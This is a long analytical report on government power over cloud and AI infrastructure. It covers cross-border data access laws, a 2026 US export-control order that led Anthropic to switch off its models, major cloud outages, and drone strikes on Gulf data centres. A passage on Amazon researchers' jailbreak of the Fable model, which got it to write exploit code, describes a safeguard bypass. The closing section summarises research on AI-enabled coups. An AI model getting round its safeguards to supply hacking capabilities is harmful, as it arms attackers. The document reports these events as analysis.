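On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The inquiry's rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked him whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft challenged unfounded requests and asked to redirect them to the customer, but had to comply with valid ones.

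Based on the published figures, such disclosures appear to be rare in criminal investigations. AWS says it has not disclosed enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government in response to any request since it began reporting the statistic in 2020. Microsoft has reported at least one US warrant that led it to disclose a foreign business customer's content stored outside the United States. Carniaux's statement could still be true, because he was talking about French data.

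The figures are much less informative about intelligence orders. US law lets companies publish the number of national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and these don't show how many concerned foreign businesses. An executive in Paris might not know about a secret directive served on the parent company, so his refusal to give a guarantee is better evidence of what the law allows than his "never" is of what happens in practice.

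### China's intelligence and data laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Intelligence agencies can ask companies directly for help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, police and state security bodies that need data for a criminal or national security investigation must follow "strict approval procedures", and companies must cooperate.

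Approval comes from within the state's security apparatus. Neither law requires a warrant from an independent court or gives a provider a specific way to challenge an order before complying. The intelligence law does let people and organisations report officials who exceed their powers, but these reports go to the authorities, usually after the event.

Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law extends abroad. Suppose a German company stores its files with Alibaba in Frankfurt. Chinese officials could press the parent company in Hangzhou, whose engineers may have privileged access. The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws, and lawyers argued in an opinion commissioned by Huawei that the law does not bind the company's foreign subsidiaries. But the law contains no clear exemption for data abroad, and a parent company in China would have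 little protection if it refused a request.

China also claims authority over data stored on its territory. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a service run by a state-owned company in Guizhou province, and stored the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities no longer had to go through the US legal system to seek those customers' data. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's approval. A US warrant for such data could therefore put Apple in the same position as Microsoft in the hospital example.

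| | US warrant under the CLOUD Act | Section 702 | China's intelligence and data laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | A judge, at investigators' request | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Police, state security and intelligence agencies |
| Who reviews | A judge, case by case | A special court reviews the programme, not each target | Officials, through internal approval |
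| Can the provider contest it? | Yes, in court | Yes, in the special court | No specific route to an independent court beforehand |
| Can it tell the customer? | Yes, unless a court forbids it | No | Generally not, for intelligence work |

### The letter to Anthropic

Governments can also order a provider to withdraw a service. Sanctions require this for particular customers. In June 2026, after the US government used export controls, Anthropic switched off two AI models for all users worldwide.

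Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to help them find and fix weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A broader bypass, or "jailbreak", might have given any Fable user access to the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos's users.

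On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

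This letter was much broader, requiring a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, whether that person was in Beijing, Paris or Anthropic's own offices in California. The requirement had no end date, and breaking it could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The order allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. A location check would not have helped, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all its customers. It also asked AWS, which offered the models through its own cloud, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. The government had written only to Anthropic, but the shutdown also affected services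 run by other companies.

### How serious was the security problem?

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases, since no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

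The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order did not keep those particular abilities from anyone, including China.

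Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The tests show that this jailbreak did little harm, but they can't rule out a worse one. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

The government published no comparable technical case. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The company had reportedly refused an earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

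In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, because the law did not require them to.

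Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute makes the suspicion reasonable, but there is no public evidence that it caused the order.

### Restoration and the lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use it again. The exemption did not cover Fable, the version with more safeguards, which remained unavailable to the public for a few more days.

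Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick based the decision on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right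 to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Only one customer is known to have sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented it. The court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

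### Whether remote access is an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

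Both provisions control exports. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model weights can stay on a machine in Virginia, and only text crosses the Atlantic. The order makes sense for ordinary users only if giving them access to the model counts as exporting it.

Under the regulations, sending technology out of the United States is an export. "Releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country is also an export, which the regulations call a deemed export. For example, an engineer who shows a foreign colleague the secret design of a jet engine may have made a deemed export even if both of them are in Ohio.

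Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary Fable user receives nothing of this kind. The user sees answers, but not the model's weights, source code or design. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access alone is not enough.

The department had also treated cloud software this way for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a provider does not export software by letting foreigners use it on the provider's servers, as long as they do not download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cautions that these opinions depended on their facts and were never a complete set of rules for the cloud. Even so, the sponsors of a bill in Congress to give BIS power over remote access apparently thought the department lacked it.

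Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving someone access to the model is closer to transferring technology than it looks.

The export rules already deal with a problem similar to distillation in ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. However, distillation may be much more useful to a rival than a partly reconstructed program.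 That is a reason for Congress or BIS to change the rule, but it does not show that the existing rule covers access.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating particular answers as controlled technology instead. Detailed instructions for making a controlled weapon part might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It does not fit the June letter well, since the letter controlled two entire models and named no such answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the order's legal authority plausible, though he found the facts murky.

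The legal case for the order was stronger where people could obtain the weights. A foreign employee who can copy them probably receives technology in the ordinary sense, and sending them to a data centre abroad looks like a conventional export. Even then, Commerce would have to show that the weights were a controlled item and explain why a rule about military intelligence in a few countries justified a ban on Canadians. The claim that access is an export looks weak for ordinary users, but a company facing criminal penalties had little reason to challenge it on a Friday evening.

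### What followed for other AI companies

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The programme was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for an open launch.

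Adam Conner criticises the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, published in August. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he objects that officials can decide in secret who gets a powerful model first, and could favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family has invested. He gives no example of this happening.

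Kessler's testimony supports the main part of Conner's argument. When asked what would make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company can still legally release a model without asking, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

The administration finished its framework for the programme in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reported that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign bank or ministry that uses an American model therefore can't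 read the rules that may decide whether it gets the next model.

Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the June shutdown proof of an American "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI systems. A sovereign cloud would help only if the model could keep running without its American maker's permission.

Members of Congress have proposed a more explicit power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Conner wants any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure and review by the courts, which the June order lacked.

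### Putting the state first in the queue

A government that urgently needs computing may want a provider to keep its machines running but use them for the state. The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to perform national defence contracts before other work. Its definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

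An authorised agency puts a priority rating on its order. Orders rated DO go ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. The supplier must normally accept a rated order and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, but it can refuse if, for example, the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. The act protects the supplier from damages claims if obeying delays other customers' orders.

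If the Defense Department placed a DX order for six months' use of 50,000 AI chips and the cloud provider had none to spare, the provider might have to pause or move other tenants' work to fill the order. Some tenants would then lose service, but the order would not entitle the department to read their data.

The Defense Department routinely uses priority ratings under the Defense Production Act for military equipment, and the government used the act in 2020 to obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 an executive order by President Joe Biden used the act's information-gathering power to make companies report on powerful AI models and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the press reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. The department chose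 the supply-chain label instead. No publicly known order under the act has displaced a cloud provider's other customers.

The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. No president is known to have used it on a data centre, and the courts have not settled whether it applies to one.

A French military planning law of August 2023 lets the government require defence suppliers to put its orders first. If a present or foreseeable threat endangers activities essential to the life of the nation, the cabinet can also requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree, with compensation. The wording is broad enough to include a data centre and the engineers who run it.

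In 2024 France's defence minister said he did not rule out using the new requisition powers in the 2023 law to speed up missile production. France had requisitioned face masks in 2020, but under public health law. The government is not publicly known to have used the 2023 law to requisition a data centre.

If France requisitioned Microsoft's sites near Paris, it would gain the buildings, the machines and the help of local staff. But it might not be able to run the sites as a cloud service if the necessary software, credentials or engineers were in the United States, where the US government could order Microsoft not to help.

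## How one fault or attack stops many services

Ordinary cloud customers also depend on distant systems, often without knowing it. A fault in Virginia can stop a London bank's app from working, and a backup site can fail at the same time as the site it backs up.

### Why backups fail together

Organisations usually protect an important service by running it at two sites, so that one can take over when the other fails. This helps less if the same problem can stop both sites.

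Suppose each of two sites is down 0.1% of the time, which is nearly nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both sites are down at the same time for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the year, which is about 32 seconds.

Now suppose a tenth of each site's failures have a cause that stops both sites, such as a faulty software update. Reliability engineers call this fraction β. If *p* is the share of time each site is down, then:

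both down = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The β*p* term covers shared failures, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 0.0001. Both sites are then down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, about a hundred times as long as if they failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Time both sites are down each year |
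|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| All | 8.8 hours |

A third site would barely help if the common causes stopped it too. If those causes account for 10% of each site's downtime, adding a third site would prevent about 25 seconds of downtime a year, whereas cutting their share to 1% would prevent 47 minutes with only two sites.

These numbers are invented, and real operators rarely know β because common-cause failures are too rare to measure well at any one site. Engineers can also only remove the causes they have thought of. The calculation assumes that the backup takes over instantly, but a person or program must first trigger the switch.

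### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services rely on.

A program that wants to use DynamoDB looks it up in the domain name system (DNS) to find machines that can take the request. Those machines change all the time, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, known as plans, and another called the Enactor puts them into DNS. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in three availability zones, so that losing a zone would not stop the updates. Two of the copies then collided:

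1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and started applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied the latest one everywhere and began a clean-up to delete very old plans.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
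4. The clean-up deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared with it.
5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, and none of the Enactors could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

All three Enactors ran the same flawed software, so spreading them across zones did not protect against the flaw. Running more than one also made this failure possible, because it required a collision between two Enactors.

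DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 pm Pacific time (7:48 am in London). Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am Pacific. Disruption continued for another 12 hours because systems that relied on DynamoDB could not recover smoothly.

EC2, the service that rents out servers, was the worst affected. Its management software holds a "lease" on each physical machine and has to renew it regularly, using DynamoDB. Many leases ran out during the fault. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers held back new requests and restarted some of the management machines, and by 5:28 am the software had recovered all the leases.

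New servers could then start, but many had no network connection because another system was still processing a backlog of network settings. This disrupted the load balancers, which share traffic among servers and regularly test whether each part is healthy. Working equipment failed these tests, and an automatic safeguard removed it from service. Engineers turned that safeguard off at 9:36 am. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 pm.

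Servers running before the fault kept running throughout, but customers lost the ability to start new ones, which the control plane handles. A shop with enough servers for the night could stay open but might not have been able to add more for the morning rush. A running server was also of little use if its program needed DynamoDB.

Some effects reached beyond Virginia. Some customers could not log in to AWS's management website in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers who used one common type of login could not run queries in Redshift, a data analysis service, in any region, because a defect made Redshift depend on a system in Virginia. Customers could not open support cases either. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied it with account details was returning wrong data, and AWS had prepared only for that system to stop responding.

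In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, and the tax authority's website was also affected. In the United States, the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood had problems. The messaging service Signal did too, since its encryption prevents Amazon from reading messages but doesn't protect the service from disruptions.

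The outage set off a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025). Customers who had copied their DynamoDB data to another region could still reach the copies there, but keeping copies costs more and would not have fixed every login problem.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could correct the flaw. A fault in its Tokyo region on 11 November 2026 had similar effects. AWS (2026) reported that existing servers kept running, but new ones failed to start or had connection problems for nearly six hours, mainly in one zone. Health data was also missing or late, so some customers could have received false alarms about working servers.

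### A government fire and a trading halt

South Korea's government depended on one site, a data centre in the city of Daejeon that it ran itself rather than through a foreign cloud provider. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were moving backup batteries away from the servers. The fire burned for about 22 hours and shut down servers that the backup batteries were meant to keep running during a power cut.

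The government first said that 647 systems were offline, including mobile identity cards, the main website for public services and the post office's banking service. It later raised the number to 709. The system that kept the inventory had also been offline, so officials had not known exactly what they had lost.

The fire directly destroyed 96 systems, including G-Drive, where civil servants stored their work files. G-Drive held about 858 terabytes and had no backup at another site. Officials said it was too large to back up, although commercial providers routinely copy much larger collections. The government had planned a backup centre in Gongju for years but had not brought it into service.

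Two months later, on the evening of 27 November 2025, cooling equipment failed at a data centre near Chicago that houses the main trading system of CME Group, one of the world's largest markets. The machines began to overheat, and CME halted trading for more than ten hours. CME runs exchanges for futures and options, contracts that businesses and investors use to fix or bet on the future price of things such as oil, wheat and government bonds. It sold the data centre to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and now leases space there. Press reports later traced the failure to staff who had not properly drained the cooling towers before freezing weather.

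Unlike the users of G-Drive, CME had a backup site, near New York. But even a reliable backup shortens an outage only if the operator switches to it, and CME chose not to because it first expected a short interruption. That choice was not obviously careless, since moving a live market can cause errors and traders' systems have to move with it.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls these strikes the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation.

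The two Emirati sites were in different availability zones of a region that has three. AWS's storage service, S3, is built to survive the loss of a whole zone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces an AWS notice saying that S3 worked normally after the first zone lost power. When the second zone failed, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, and so did the website and commands that customers use to manage their systems.

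At the first site, the fire department shut off the generators as well as the mains, so backup power did not help, according to The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

Distance between zones protects much less against an attacker who can choose several targets than against a fire or flood. If an enemy sends a drone to each site, the failures all depend on a single decision, so β in the earlier arithmetic is close to one for that kind of failure.

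AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, but on 6 March it acknowledged that some of the tools for doing so, its backup services for servers, disks and databases, were impaired, according to *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a status page from Securiti, an AWS customer. Customers who already had copies elsewhere could restart from them, while the rest had to hope that AWS would recover their data. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that remote backups are the customer's responsibility and that many recovery plans relied only on having several zones.

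### Banks in the Emirates

Several of the UAE's largest banks had problems with their digital services at the same time. *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (Khan, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours, though its branches, cash machines and web banking stayed open. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also lost some digital services. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* adds that the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages.

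The banks did not publicly blame AWS, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said the connection was unclear. The timing makes a connection likely, and The Stack reported that a source had told Reuters the outage affected financial institutions that use AWS. On 5 March, the day after Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its app, the governor of the Central Bank of the UAE said in *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026) that banks were operating "efficiently and without disruption nationwide".

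The UAE's central bank requires banks to keep customer and transaction data inside the country, The National (2026) reported. AWS had only one region in the UAE, so a bank that followed this rule and used only AWS could not keep a full copy of its data in another AWS region. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank soon gave banks short-term permission to move some data abroad. This suggests that the central bank was worried. By then, some banks were trying to move data out of an already damaged region.

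*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this as evidence against keeping critical data in one country. Customers who could spread their work across borders had an alternative. But Iranian media had also listed other American technology companies' sites in the region as targets, so moving from Amazon to Microsoft within the Gulf might not have made customers much safer. A bank that moves its data abroad also puts it under another state's jurisdiction.

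### What Amazon could not recover

In early March, AWS expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. In April, a second zone in its Bahrain region failed, taking the whole region offline. At the end of that month, AWS expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover anything held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). It was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain, it said it had "exhausted every option" (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). AWS said most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere. Customers with no other copy lost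 their data permanently.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a "military objective". Attackers may not target civilian objects. An object becomes a military objective if it passes both parts of a test:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

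The test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the test still binds them as customary law, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security. The test applies equally to the side that started the war and the side defending itself.

An Amazon building is a lawful target only if the building itself serves the military or is about to. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. A site that processes intelligence for current operations would qualify, but one that only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers would not, even if the rangers work for an army agency. A site would also not become a target just because it once trained an AI model that the military now uses. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer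 quoted by The Intercept (2026), said that continuing to train such a model there could make the site a target.

The law is harder to apply to shared sites. Suppose an air force rents five of the 100 racks in a commercial data centre to analyse video from its drones, and hospitals and banks use the other 95. Most lawyers would say that the whole building becomes a military objective if the five racks qualify as one. An attack could still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, or if the attacker failed to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

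Lawyers disagree about what to count as harm. The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker cannot hit one part of a military objective without damaging the rest, damage to the civilian parts does not count separately. On this view the attacker could ignore damage to the 95 civilian racks, but not harm to the technicians in the building or the people next door. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to civilian servers it can identify. The attacker would also have to consider a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the five military racks.

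An attacker has to count the patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its records, but does not have to count bank customers who merely can't reach their accounts for a day. Between these cases, lawyers have not settled whether losing the use of a system counts when nobody is hurt and nothing else breaks. They also disagree about whether data is an "object", which would make erasing a million people's files a form of damage in itself. Lost use and erased data are the harms that attacks on data centres are most likely to cause.

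Backups make it harder to weigh a strike's military advantage against the harm to civilians. UNIDIR argues that an attacker should ignore any backup the enemy has when judging whether a strike offers a definite advantage. Just Security's analysis agrees that striking one of several copies can still offer such an advantage, but adds that the advantage may be small and so justify less civilian harm. If the air force could resume its video analysis elsewhere within minutes, destroying the hospitals' servers would be hard to justify.

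### Whether the strikes on Amazon were lawful

No public evidence shows that any military was using the Gulf sites. US rules generally require cloud providers to keep Defense Department data in the United States or on the department's premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Armed forces might still have used the sites to run AI systems closer to the fighting, where delays matter more, but that is speculation.

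Iran's explanation for the strikes weakens its legal position. State television said they were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. An attacker must find out a site's role before striking it, and treat the site as civilian if there is too much doubt. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites. It suggests other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf and making the war felt in daily life, but neither would make a civilian building a lawful target.

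Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Just Security's analysis does not reach a final verdict, because little is known about what the sites hosted and what Iran knew. On the public evidence, Boulanin's view seems more likely to be right. Secret military use could make the buildings military objectives, but it would not show that Iran had good reason to believe they were when it attacked.

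States that use commercial data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, which can mean keeping military work away from civilian systems. Microsoft already has cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia reserved for the US Defense Department. Separate sites cost more and are easier to identify as targets, but an attack on one is less likely to destroy a hospital's records. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, but existing law contains no such exemption.

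A customer usually can't tell whether a military rents space in the same data centre, and the provider may not know either. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". A hospital's computer systems can therefore end up in a data centre that is a military objective, even though the hospital never chose to put them in one.

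### Whether large providers fail less often

The case for large providers is that most organisations would do worse alone. Few hospitals or councils can afford three separate sites, engineers on duty all night and regular tests of their backups. AWS's storage in the UAE survived the loss of one data centre zone. Many organisations running their own systems would have lost the only copy of their records in such an event. The South Korean government ran G-Drive itself and lost it to a single fire in Daejeon.

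Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to clouds abroad, and it kept expanding its online public services during the war. RUSI cites Ukraine's experience as evidence that a cloud spread across several countries can be more resilient than data centres in a single country.

Banking services often failed even when there was no regional cloud outage. Nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies told a parliamentary committee that they had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025. That is an average of about 41 hours a year for each firm, nearly three times the length of Amazon's October outage. The comparison is rough because many of the firms' incidents affected only one service, and some of their systems may already have been running in the cloud.

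Large providers also have fires. One at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Some customers lost data permanently because their backups were at the same site. Nobody publishes figures that would allow a fair comparison of outages before and after organisations moved to the cloud. Providers describe their largest failures publicly, but a company may not disclose a flood in its own server room.

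A typical customer plausibly has fewer outages with a large provider, but the public can still be worse off at the worst moments because many services fail at once. Suppose 100 banks each run their own systems, which fail independently and are down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If they all move to one cloud region that is down 0.05% of the time, each bank's outages fall to about 4.4 hours a year, but all 100 banks are down during the same hours.

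Before the move, a shopper with cards from two of these banks could expect both cards to be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. Since the move, whenever one card stops working, the other does too.

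## What control of AI data centres makes possible

The former Amazon worker who copied Capital One's records used her victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Someone who owns or takes over AI chips can instead use them to run AI models that write software, read documents or look for security flaws. Until recently, that work required skilled people, who had to be paid and could refuse to do it.

### From chips to workers

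AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and that an "AI worker" is one stream of work at 50 tokens a second. The data centre can then run two million AI workers at once:

100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000

One chip can serve many workers because each time it fetches the model weights from memory to produce a token, it can use them for hundreds of requests at once. It also has to fetch data about the text each worker has read so far, so long documents reduce the number of workers it can serve.

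More realistic figures come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It estimates how fast the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a downloadable Chinese model with about a trillion weights. Epoch started from the chips' specifications and adjusted the results to fit 111 test runs of the previous Kimi model. It assumed that each user would get at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing Epoch's totals by the number of chips gives these figures for a data centre with 100,000 of them:

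| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per chip per second | AI workers at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 17 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 5 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 420,000 |

Epoch uses the lower two rows to represent AI agents, which read much more than they write. Two million workers is therefore plausible, though the real number could be several times higher or lower. Closed models such as Claude may also run faster or slower than Kimi.

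A site with 100,000 chips is no longer exceptional. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had the most computing power of any AI data centre, equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months. The Abilene campus has the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, which is roughly the peak speed of 400,000 GB200s.

An AI worker in this sense may do more or less than a person. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, the model would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to do such a task. Because it can work all day and night, it would do the work of between about half a person and five people with eight-hour days. Two million AI workers would match roughly 1 million to 11 million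 people.

Epoch combined this method with one based on the speed of human thought. It estimated that the chips OpenAI then used to run its models could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could do at the time, and newer models can do more.

### Why rulers might need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It focuses mainly on future systems that surpass human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Political leaders, military commanders or the heads of an AI company could misuse these systems.

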